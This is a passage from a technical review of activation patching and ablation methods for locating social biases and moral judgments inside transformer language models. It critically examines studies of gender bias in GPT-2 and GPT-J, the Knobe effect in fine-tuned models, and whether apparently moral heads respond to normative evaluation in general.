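$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

If $M$ is the [CLS] state, this interaction is zero for "early route only" and "layer-1 attention only", −2.0 for "both needed" and +2.0 for "either is enough". Because the total effect is negative, a negative interaction means that the two parts reinforce each other, and a positive one means that they overlap. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising result the pure indirect effect and the noising result the natural indirect effect. Vig and colleagues, following Pearl, call the denoising result the natural indirect effect.

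The interaction is small when the two inputs produce similar activations, or when the later layers are nearly linear between them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads in both directions and found a rank correlation of 0.996 when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when they replaced all the names in a sentence. The moral model's dilemmas differ in only two tokens, but the model has a nonlinear classifier, so researchers should measure the interaction rather than assume it is small. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests removal and recovery in both directions on the same set of heads.

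### Probability or logit difference

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring effects by the logit difference, the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for the other. The moral model has only two options, so its single score $f$ already serves this purpose. Converting $f$ into a probability compresses values far from zero and can distort the measured recovery. Suppose the clean score is −6 and the corrupted score is 0. A patch that brings the score to −3 recovers 50 percent of the difference in $f$ but 91 percent of the difference in probability.

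Measuring probability can also miss components that work against an answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted input left the correct name with an average probability of 0.03. No patch could lower the average by more than that, so this measure missed a head that logit difference detected. When Goel and colleagues removed neurons, they measured agreement with labels, which is cruder still because each answer either matches or doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such all-or-nothing measures better suited to confirming a circuit than to searching for one.

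Logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may push it toward indifference, which can look like removing a specific preference. In the invented example, damage that moved the criminals run from −1.8 to 0 would seem to remove 90 percent of the bias, because the men-only score is 0.2. A better corrupted input would put the criminals on side 0 and the men on side 1. If the slight preference for side 1 stays the same, that dilemma scores 2.2, and the same damage covers only 45 percent of the distance between the two scores. Denoising into the men-only run also helps, since random damage is unlikely to create a strong preference against criminals.

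### What to put in place of a removed activation

Ablation can work with a single dilemma, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement value. Suppose, in another invented example, that a head adds −3.0 to the score when criminals are present and −1.0 when they are not, that half the reference dilemmas contain criminals, and that later components simply add the head's contribution. Only −2.0 of the −3.0 depends on the criminals.

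| Replacement for the head's output | New contribution | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +3.0 |
| Mean over all reference dilemmas | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Mean over dilemmas without criminals | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Output from three men against three men (resampling) | −1.0 | +2.0 |

Zero ablation overstates the effect because it also removes the constant −1.0, which later components may rely on. *Interpretability in the Wild* used mean ablation instead for this reason, after zero ablation gave noisy results. But replacing the activation with its mean over all reference dilemmas understates the effect, because that mean still contains half of the information about criminals. The choice of reference dilemmas therefore matters as much as the decision to use a mean. Resampling from the paired dilemma, which is the same operation as noising, controls exactly which information changes. *reward-lens*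 (2026), a software library for models that score answers, suggests zero ablation only when no contrasting pair is available.

Li and Subramani also describe optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the constant that harms the model's performance least. Another method adds random noise to the input embeddings instead. Zhang and Nanda warn that noise can disrupt a model's normal operation. Certain heads in GPT-2 put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but when the input was noisy they split it between two names, 0.26 and 0.21. In the moral model, noise could turn the embedding for "three" into a vector that represents no count.

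*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers often do not state the replacement value, the measure or the reference data. In the moral model, Goel and colleagues removed the 45 selected neurons by setting their activations to zero. The drop of 1.2 percentage points in agreement therefore combines the loss of information about the characters with the loss of the neurons' average activation. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a paired dilemma in which the model favours the other side would isolate what the neurons contribute to the choice.

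## Where biases were found in pretrained language models

Researchers began patching pretrained language models to locate social biases several years before Goel and colleagues trained the two-layer moral model. Most of this work concerns gender, and much of it uses GPT-2. The moral model's decision always comes from the [CLS] token. Sentences have no equivalent fixed position, so researchers have to specify both a token and a layer when they say where a bias is located in a language model. Several apparent disagreements between the studies arise because they examined different tokens.

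### Gender in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment on five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. In one, they extended the pronoun-ratio test on "The nurse said that" to 17 templates and 169 occupations, and replaced each occupation with "man" or "woman", whichever contradicted the stereotype. They then patched individual "neurons" at the occupation's token. In this study, a neuron is one of the numbers in the hidden state, not a unit of an MLP block.

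In GPT-2 small, patching about 4 percent of these numbers had as much effect as patching all of them. Of the selected numbers, 57 percent came from the embedding and the layer directly after it. The large share from these early layers is partly guaranteed by the design, because patching the whole embedding at the occupation's token is the same as replacing the word and so must produce the full effect. By the later layers, attention has copied some of the information to other tokens, which a patch at the occupation's token doesn't change.

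The numbers seemed to reinforce each other. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching them one at a time added up to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap arises because the effect is measured as a ratio, and proportional changes compound. Many small increases that add up to 4.0 compound to about $e^{4.0} - 1 \approx 54$ even if the numbers don't interact. The same calculation for GPT-2 large gives only 7, but the measured effect was 96.9, so compounding doesn't explain the whole gap. Differences between sentences also matter, since a few very large ratios can dominate an average.

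The other experiment used puzzles such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by either "was caring" or "was screaming". The first continuation fits the nurse and the second fits the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention weights from that final word. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. One head in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical occupation, and one in layer 4 attended to the other person.

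Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a set of ten that leaves them out can match the full effect. Vig and colleagues also filtered the sentences for the main analysis, dropping those with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small and raised the average effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The ten-head result therefore applies to the sentences in which the bias is clearest.

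An untrained GPT-2 small with random weights had an effect of 0.12 on the occupation sentences, compared with 112.3 after training, and the effect in its attention heads was not concentrated in the middle layers. This supports the claim that training produced the pattern. Results from other models were less uniform. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations and spread out under another. The location of the effect also depended on the question. When the researchers replaced occupations with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect in GPT-2 medium was spread fairly evenly over the layers.

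### Three searches through the same 144 heads

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) compared three search methods on GPT-2 small. They used 5,083 occupation sentences and patched at the final token, where the model predicts "he" or "she".

- **Ordinary patching** replaced one head's output at a time, and the researchers kept the ten heads with the largest effects.
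- **Automated circuit discovery** (ACDC) tested connections instead of heads. It discarded each connection whose replacement changed the difference in pronoun probability by less than 0.01.
- **DiffMask+**, their own method, trained a switch for every head, much as circuit probing does for neurons. Training favoured settings that shifted the pronoun as far as possible while replacing few heads and changing the rest of the output little.

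Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods. Three random sets of ten would share about 0.05 heads on average, so chance cannot explain the overlap. The agreement shows that the result does not depend much on the search procedure. But all three methods used the same sentences, replacement words and token, so it does not show whether other sentences would lead to the same heads.

Chintam and colleagues found most of the heads in the last four layers, whereas the earlier study found them in layers 4 and 5. They attribute the difference to the dataset, and the two tasks do require heads to do different things at the final token. In the nurse-and-farmer puzzle, the final word is gendered, and heads have to find the person it refers to. In "The nurse said that", the final word carries no gender, so heads have to bring information about the nurse to it. The methods also differed, since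 the earlier study patched only attention weights and Chintam and colleagues patched whole head outputs. Only patching whole outputs would detect a head that attends equally to "nurse" and "man" but copies different vectors from them.

Chintam and colleagues then fine-tuned selected parts of the model on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The bias scores in the table are the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.50 means no overall preference. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. All results for fine-tuned models are averages over five runs.

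| Part fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Occupation sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.7 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Ten heads from ordinary patching | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |

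On CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs covering many gender stereotypes, only the located heads improved the score when fine-tuned. On WinoBias, which uses occupation puzzles, ten random heads did at least as well as the located ones. Fine-tuning ten heads harmed the model's general language ability far less than fine-tuning the whole model, whether the heads were located or random. Knowing the location therefore added two or three percentage points on one benchmark, plus a slightly larger change on the sentences the researchers had used to find the heads.

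The table omits the heads from ACDC because their published results match those for ordinary patching on every measure. One of the two published rows may be an accidental copy, because the two methods seem to have found different heads. DiffMask+ shares five of its ten heads with both methods and has four that neither found, so the remaining head must have been found by only one of them.

### From the occupation to the end of the sentence

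Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, examined both ends of this route in the largest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They measured bias as the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Adding random noise to the embeddings of all tokens reduced this difference by an average of 0.229 in GPT-2 and 0.354 in GPT-J over 1,000 sentences. They then restored parts of the clean run and recorded how much of the difference came back.

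Restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect in the lower layers, at the last token of the occupation, while for attention outputs the effect was largest in the upper layers, at the final token of the sentence. In the largest GPT-2 model, some upper MLP blocks also contributed. Cai and colleagues also restored hidden states while keeping the MLP outputs at their noisy values. Lower-layer states then lost their effect, while upper-layer states kept most of theirs. This supports their account, in which lower MLP blocks add a gender association to the occupation and upper attention carries it to the point of prediction.

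The map is coarse because the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at once, more than a third of GPT-J's 28. Restoring a single block had too little effect to measure well. The absolute difference also ignores direction, so a patch that made the model strongly expect "he" after "nurse" would count as restoring the bias.

Cai and colleagues then tested the lower MLP blocks by changing their weights. For each of 299 occupations, they computed the output vector that a block would need for "he" and "she" to become equally likely. They looked for new weights $\hat W$ that produce these neutral outputs and leave other outputs alone:

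$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W E - V^* \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat W P - W P \rVert^2$$

Here $E$ contains the block's internal activations for occupations, $V^*$ the neutral outputs, $P$ the activations for ordinary text and $W$ the original weights. Applying the edit to three groups of layers in GPT-J gave the following gaps between "he" and "she", in percentage points.

| Layers edited | WinoGender | WinoBias | Occupation sentences |
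|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| 3–8 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| 13–18 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 12.8 |
| 21–26 | 21.0 | 28.1 | 23.1 |

Editing the lower layers worked best, and editing the upper ones made the bias worse on two of the three datasets. The same happened in two Llama models. The edit had little effect on GPT-J's other abilities. For example, accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, fell from 69.1 to 68.6 percent, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 42.9. The gap also shrank for ten occupations the edit had not targeted, from 16.3 to 10.3 points.

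Cai and colleagues regard the comparison between layers as confirmation of their map. It supports what the map shows about MLP blocks, but it can't settle what the map shows about attention, because the edit always targets the occupation's token. By layer 21, attention may already have carried the association to the final token, so editing the occupation's token would be too late. The paper's figure for the average reduction in bias, 71.4 percent, also needs correcting, because the results in its own table of five models and three datasets average about 59 percent.

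### Connections that change with the wording

All these experiments concern gender and occupations. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) added nationality and examined edges (the connections between components) in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama 2. They gave the models prompts such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities. A separate classifier labeled the sentence positive or negative when completed with each of the ten most likely next words. The main bias score was the total probability of the positive words minus that of the negative ones.

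The researchers needed a neutral version of each prompt for patching. In the nationality prompts, they replaced the nationality term with a meaningless word ("Abc people are so") or with "Emirati", for which they had observed no bias. In the gender prompts, they replaced the occupation with "xyz" or with "broadcaster", the occupation with the most balanced predictions. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each edge contributes to the bias score. They ranked edges by the absolute size of this effect, so an edge that suppresses a bias can rank as high as one that produces it.

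In all three models, the most important edges were concentrated in a small number of layers. But the selected edges differed between nationality and gender, and they changed when the researchers reworded the prompts. Some of this instability is easy to explain, because one gender prompt describes a doctor who makes a mistake and the other describes a doctor who performs a miracle. The two nationality prompts are a better test of the effect of rewording, because they differ only in that one begins with "As expected".

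Fine-tuning also changed which edges were important, even when the training text had nothing to do with the bias and the bias stayed the same. A map of important edges may therefore apply only to one set of weights. An engineer who locates a bias and then updates the model for another purpose would have to locate it again. The estimates may add to the instability, since attribution patching relies on gradients and small errors can change which edges rank highest.

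Chandna and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by replacing the important edges' values with those from the neutral prompt. This reduced biased output, but it also made the models worse at other language tasks, including recognising the names of people and places and judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Changing an edge that carries the word "Afghan" to later layers could plausibly cause such damage, because the model also needs that word for tasks unrelated to bias.

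### How far the locations agree

The results for gender fit together better once the token is listed beside the layer.

| Study and component | Token examined | Most influential layers |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, hidden-state numbers | Occupation | Embedding and the first layer |
| Cai and colleagues, MLP blocks | Occupation | Lower |
| Vig and colleagues, attention weights | Final word, a pronoun | Middle |
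| Chintam and colleagues, attention heads | Final word | Upper |
| Cai and colleagues, attention blocks | Final word | Upper |

Early layers matter at the occupation word, and later attention matters at the end of the sentence. This resembles the two-step route in the moral model, in which layer 0 changes a character's token and layer 1 carries the result to [CLS]. Whether gender bias appears "early" or "late" therefore depends on which token is examined. A study of only the attention heads at the final token will tend to find it late, because that token is where the last step happens.

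This may explain why late layers have a reputation for holding social bias. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work on attention heads, which placed bias in the last four layers of GPT-2, the last third of the layers in GPT-J and Llama, and the last layer of BERT. Some of these findings rest on how strongly the heads attend to demographic words, a measure with the same weakness as the importance score in the moral model. Not all correlational studies find bias mainly in late layers. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared activations for stereotypical and other pairings of pronouns and occupations, and found the largest differences in layers 0 and 8.

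Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, could not reproduce an earlier result that placed the attention heads carrying bias mainly in late layers. The method asks a model loaded questions, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and separates answers that pick a group from answers that decline. It then scores how strongly each head's output points along a reference direction in each set. Heads that score highly only when the model picks a group are supposed to carry the bias. The average position of these heads was layer 11.7 in Qwen-2.5-7B, where an even spread would give 13.5, and layer 13.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, where an even spread would give 15.5. None of the eight combinations of model, reference direction and labelling rule that Alam tested showed a concentration in late layers.

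Removing the selected heads did not help either, since no set that Alam tested reduced how often the models picked a group. The instructions in the prompt explained 64 percent of the variance in the heads' scores. Alam did not repeat the original study exactly, using 60 questions instead of 2,516 and compressed versions of the models. The result still conflicts with earlier work, which *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) summarises as showing that a few heads contribute disproportionately to stereotypes and that masking them reduces measured bias.

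### The Knobe effect in fine-tuned models

None of these studies deals with a moral judgment. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) comes closer. It examines the Knobe effect, which is people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even if the person responsible cared equally little about it. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knows that it will kill babies, and does not care. The model answers on a scale from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

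The researchers used 40 scenarios with harmful side effects and 40 with helpful ones, and sampled 283 answers to each. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each pair of ratings below gives the average for harmful side effects, then the average for helpful ones. The last column gives the smallest gap they obtained by patching the fine-tuned model.

| Model | Base ratings | Base gap | Fine-tuned ratings | Fine-tuned gap | Smallest gap after patching |
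|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59, 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15, 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61, 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06, 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76, 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92, 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

For comparison, in an earlier study 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios, with averages of 7.62 and 4.47, a gap of 3.15. Fine-tuning raised the intentionality ratings for both harmful and helpful side effects, but it raised them more for harmful ones, which clearly widened the gap in all three models.

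Raimondi and colleagues describe the base models as unbiased, but these models may have been unable to do the task, as with the base version of Gemma-3-4B. Two of them gave average ratings close to 5, which is also the average of numbers picked at random from 0 to 10. The models' ratings of plainly deliberate and plainly accidental acts would help show whether they could do the task.

The researchers compared average hidden states for harmful and helpful scenarios to find the effect inside the models. The differences were small throughout the base models and large in the middle-to-late layers of the tuned ones. This comparison shows only where the two kinds of scenario are distinguishable. Raw differences also tend to grow with depth because hidden states do, so Alam standardised head scores within each layer. The case for a causal location therefore depends on the patching experiment.

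### What replacing a whole hidden state can locate

Raimondi and colleagues ran the same scenario through both versions of a model. At one layer $l$, they replaced the tuned model's hidden state with the base model's, and let the tuned model compute the rest. They repeated this for each layer. Because layers after $l$ receive nothing except that hidden state, the patched model is a hybrid:

$$\text{hybrid}_l = T_L \circ \cdots \circ T_{l+1} \circ B_l \circ \cdots \circ B_1$$

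$B$ and $T$ stand for base and tuned layers, and $L$ is the number of layers. Patching at layer 20 therefore reverses the effect of fine-tuning on all of layers 1 to 20, not just layer 20.

Suppose fine-tuning created the whole gap of 1.60 by changing layer 10 of a 32-layer model. The hybrids would behave like this:

| Patch at | Does the hybrid contain tuned layer 10? | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | Yes | 1.60 |
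| Layer 9 | Yes | 1.60 |
| Layer 10 | No | 0.00 |
| Layer 20 | No | 0.00 |
| Layer 31 | No | 0.00 |

Every patch from layer 10 onwards removes the gap, so a researcher who looked only at the result for layer 20 would place the bias ten layers too late. Some reduction is also certain before the test is run, because a patch at the last layer leaves only the tuned model's read-out. The hybrid is then almost the base model and should have almost the same gap.

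When the gap vanishes, the tuned layers after $l$ cannot produce the Knobe effect from the base model's hidden state, so changes at or before layer $l$ are necessary. These changes may be spread over many layers, and later tuned layers may be necessary as well. The paper concludes that patching "just a critical layer" removes the effect. This is correct about where the researchers intervened, but it doesn't show that this layer holds the bias.

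Comparing neighbouring patches would narrow down the location. The hybrids for layers $l-1$ and $l$ differ only in whether layer $l$ is tuned, so a sudden drop between them would point to that layer, at least when all the earlier layers come from the base model. A more direct test would replace a single layer's weights in the tuned model with the base weights. Conversely, if inserting a single tuned layer into the base model created a gap, that layer would be enough to produce the effect.

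The near-zero gaps also need a closer look because the researchers tried every layer and reported the smallest result, which will usually look better than the result for a layer chosen beforehand. Choosing the layer on half of the scenarios and measuring the gap on the other half would correct for this. The patched gaps are also smaller than the base models' own gaps, at 0.00 compared with 0.24 in Llama and 0.03 compared with 0.51 in Gemma. A patch that merely restored the base model's judgment should produce roughly the same gap as the base model.

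A model that answers 5 to every question also has a gap of exactly zero. The average ratings after patching would distinguish this from a balanced judgment, but the paper reports only the gaps. Average ratings of 6.5 for both kinds of side effect, with sensible variation between scenarios, would support the claim that the patch removed a bias, while identical ratings for every scenario would mean that the hybrid's answers no longer depended on the question.

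### Side effects and model size

Raimondi and colleagues address part of this concern by testing the patched models on four standard multiple-choice benchmarks. Performance did not collapse, which makes a general breakdown unlikely. They describe the losses as "only minor regressions around 1%", but this is true only of averages in which gains cancel losses. The table gives the change from the tuned model to the patched one, in percentage points.

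| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.3 | −0.2 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.3 | +3.3 | +5.9 | −9.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +1.8 | −0.7 | −2.3 | −4.8 | −1.5 |

Mistral's average change was small, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 0.559 to 0.461. Fine-tuning had raised this score from 0.426, so the patch removed about three quarters of the improvement. Mistral's score on MMLU, a measure of general knowledge, rose to 0.593, almost exactly the base model's 0.595. On three of the four benchmarks, patched Mistral is closer to the base model than to the tuned one. This is what one would expect if the patch undid much of the fine-tuning, including the Knobe effect. The patch was more selective in Llama, whose TruthfulQA score barely changed, though it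 removed more than half of what fine-tuning had added to Llama's MMLU score.

The researchers also tested three other model sizes. Fine-tuning changed the gap from −0.05 to 1.70 in a Llama model with one billion parameters, from −0.09 to 3.08 in a Gemma model with two billion, and from 0.39 to 6.07 in a Gemma model with 27 billion. The gap grew with size in the three Gemma models but not in the two Llama models. Most of the growth between the two larger Gemma models came from lower ratings for helpful side effects, because ratings for harmful ones were already close to the maximum of 10. These runs tested only the models' answers, so all the evidence about layers comes from the three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

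## Whether a located component responds to morality or to something broader

Altering a component that affects moral verdicts may also change nonmoral ones, such as whether a mural is ugly. Most studies of moral judgment in language models cannot rule this out, because they compare moral texts only with immoral or neutral ones. Raimondi and colleagues, for instance, looked for the Knobe effect by comparing harmful side effects with helpful ones, but any component that distinguishes bad outcomes from good ones would respond to that difference. To show that a component is specific to morality, researchers need comparison cases that require a similar judgment by a nonmoral standard.

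### How neurons came to be called moral

Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activation differs between moral and immoral statements. They wrote pairs of such statements for six areas of morality, including care, fairness and loyalty. One pair contrasts a duty to help a stranger in distress with the view that ignoring the stranger is acceptable. A neuron counted as moral if it was more active for the moral statement in at least 55 to 60 percent of pairs and the difference in activation exceeded a threshold, typically 0.005. The percentage test is lenient because, with 50 pairs, a neuron unrelated to morality would reach 55 percent by chance about one time in four and 60 percent about one time in ten.

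Some models answered with less empathy when neurons linked to care were set to zero. The control was a smaller set of morally neutral statements. A neuron that responds to any kind of approval could activate differently on the two halves of a moral pair, stay inactive on neutral statements, and so be mistaken for a moral neuron. Some neurons linked to sanctity also responded to punctuation or sentence structure, and removing them sometimes made the text less coherent.

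Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, tested whether neurons could push a verdict in either direction. They used 284 minimal pairs in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they computed the difference between the MLP outputs at the last token, added a multiple of it during a new run, and measured how far this shifted the output from words like "wrong" toward words like "acceptable". A shift counted only if it exceeded 95 percent of the shifts that the same method caused on prompts about the weather or geography.

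At the greatest strength, 1.2, the push succeeded on 57 pairs, or 20.1 percent, compared with only 10 pairs at 1.0. Part of this increase may arise because Liga and Yu set the threshold using strengths of at most 1.0. They also pushed only the one, five or ten neurons per layer that differed most between the two versions, and report that such small sets could flip an answer and flip it back. They first tested each neuron and reversed the push if it moved the answer the wrong way. Any neuron with some influence on words like "right" and "wrong" could therefore qualify, and the weather prompts do not test whether it would also change a verdict on table manners.

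Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, used labels instead of interventions. Transluce, an interpretability platform, provides an automatically generated description of what each neuron responds to. Dasdan and colleagues labelled a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "justice", "harm" or "safety", and then excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used the word in another sense. On 54 moral prompts, about 5 percent of the neurons they kept from the platform's lists had the label. The highest-ranked ethical neuron was typically third for trolley dilemmas and ninth for the other prompts.

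The study used no matched non-moral prompts, so the 5 percent figure has no baseline. A non-moral prompt, such as a recipe, might produce the same figure. The paper acknowledges this, and also that only interventions could show whether the labelled neurons affect the verdict.

| Study | A neuron counts as moral if | Non-moral comparison | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schacht and Lanquillon | its activation differs between moral and immoral statements | Neutral statements | It responds to approval in general |
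| Liga and Yu | pushing it changes the verdict on a moral pair | Weather and geography prompts | It affects every good-or-bad verdict |
| Dasdan and colleagues | its description contains an ethics word | None | It has no effect on the verdict |

### Separating moral content from the word "morally"

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, built the missing controls. They point out that a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the answer could be responding to any of these.

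To test whether a component responds to morality or to something broader, the researchers wrote minimal pairs that differ by one to three tokens and require judgment by different standards. They call the pairs with a non-moral standard "normative".

| Standard | Better version / worse version |
|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudential (the person's own interests) | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
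| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |

A further group of descriptive pairs judges nobody's conduct, for example a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought.

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each belonged to. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators picked the version intended to be better, at least four identified the intended kind of standard, and the moral ratings fell within set limits. This left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the normative pairs 0.2.

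The researchers then ran the pairs through 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, made up of seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and their instruction-tuned versions. Each phrase came after two example sentences, one calling a sunny day good and one calling a flat tire bad, and ended in either "is morally" or "is". The model's score for a phrase is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones. The gap is the score for the better version minus the score for the worse one.

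### A head's share of the effect

Before writing the new pairs, the researchers had searched for moral heads using 73 older moral pairs and 32 descriptive controls. They patched one head at a time from the better version of a pair into the worse one and recorded the effect on the score, $e_{ih}$, for each pair $i$ and head $h$. In each model, they selected the ten heads whose average absolute effect on moral pairs most exceeded the effect on controls.

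By this measure nearly every head looks moral. In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on controls, and the average effect over all heads was 2.25 times as large. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect by the sum over all heads on the same pair:

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

The invented numbers below show what this changes.

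| | Effect on a moral pair | Effect on an etiquette pair | Ratio of effects | Shares | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 50%, 50% | 1 |
| Head B | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 | 30%, 10% | 3 |
| All other heads | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 | 20%, 40% | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 100%, 100% | |

Head A's effect is twice as large on the moral pair as on the other pair, but so is the whole model's effect, and the head accounts for half of it on both pairs. Head B's share of the model's effect is three times as large on the moral pair as on the other pair, so it is the better candidate for a moral head.

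Shares would not change if every head in a model contributed proportionally more to moral verdicts. They also don't show the direction of each effect, because they are computed from absolute values.

The choice of controls also inflated the raw effects. The older control pairs covered topics such as the weather in Paris, ended in phrases like "is typically", and used different answer words from the moral pairs. In a pilot with Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers instead compared the moral pairs with 81 normative pairs that also ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words. The average ratio of moral to control raw effects fell from 2.25 to 1.03. The larger effects on moral pairs had therefore come from the ending, the answer words or the difference between normative and descriptive statements, not from moral content. The pilot doesn't show which of these three mattered.

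### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

Liga and colleagues divided the ten heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on normative pairs in each model, then took the geometric mean of these ratios over the 14 models. They decided beforehand to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as too close to 1 to indicate moral specificity. The table gives this ratio and two others, with confidence intervals in brackets.

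| Ratio of shares | With "morally" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Moral to normative | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) |
| Normative to descriptive, about a thing | 1.19 (1.13–1.26) | 1.21 (1.14–1.28) |
| Normative to descriptive, about a person | 1.11 (1.04–1.19) | 1.00 (0.92–1.09) |

The ten heads account for the same share of a model's preference on moral pairs, such as those about mocking a child, as on non-moral pairs, such as those about avoiding a host. This is strong evidence against moral specialisation, because the researchers chose these heads for their large effects on moral pairs, and that choice should, if anything, push the ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share above 1. The heads' effect also doesn't depend on the cue word. Without it, their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

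The top head alone had a ratio of 1.12 with the cue word and 0.95 without it, and both intervals included 1. This gives no clear evidence that the average of 1.00 over ten heads combines one moral head with nine that offset it. Results for single models are less certain than the pooled ones. With the cue word, the ratios ranged from 0.83 to 1.22, and the interval lay entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 in only eight of the 14 models. When the researchers dropped the two example sentences and kept "is morally", the pooled ratio rose to 1.12, with an interval that excluded 1. There may therefore be a small moral preference with that wording, which the original search also used.

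The heads apparently take part in good-or-bad evaluation generally, and somewhat more when the phrase is about a person, so even "normative" is too narrow a name for what they do. At first they seemed to contribute about a fifth more to judgments of conduct than to descriptions. But the descriptive pairs were all about things, so Liga and colleagues wrote 58 more in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue word, the heads contributed the same share to these pairs as to judgments of conduct.

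### Selecting on one set of pairs and testing on another

If a researcher picks the ten highest of 512 noisy values, some will be high by luck, and testing them on the same data will appear to confirm the choice. In an earlier analysis of features, which describe hidden states rather than heads, two measures of moral specificity fell from 17.85 to 1.92 and from 19.56 to 1.49 once the researchers accounted for selection.

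Testing on new pairs corrects for luck in choosing the heads, but heads chosen on moral pairs will still tend to contribute a slightly larger share on new moral pairs than on normative ones, even if they respond to some incidental difference in topic or wording. This happens because each head's share varies somewhat between any two sets of pairs. In the pilot, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share on moral than on normative pairs.

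Liga and colleagues measured this tendency by choosing ten heads on half of the moral pairs and testing them on the other half, then doing the same with heads chosen on normative pairs. The figures below give the share on the category used to choose the heads, compared with the share on the other category.

| Prompt | Heads chosen on moral pairs | Heads chosen on normative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, then "is morally" | 1.04 | 1.01 |
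| Examples, then "is" | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| "is morally" alone | 1.18 | 0.93 |

With the examples and the cue word, neither group favours its own category by more than a few percent. The other two rows show modest preferences in opposite directions. A researcher who had run only the third prompt and the moral selection would have reported heads with an 18 percent preference for morality that held on new data.

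### What happens without the ten heads

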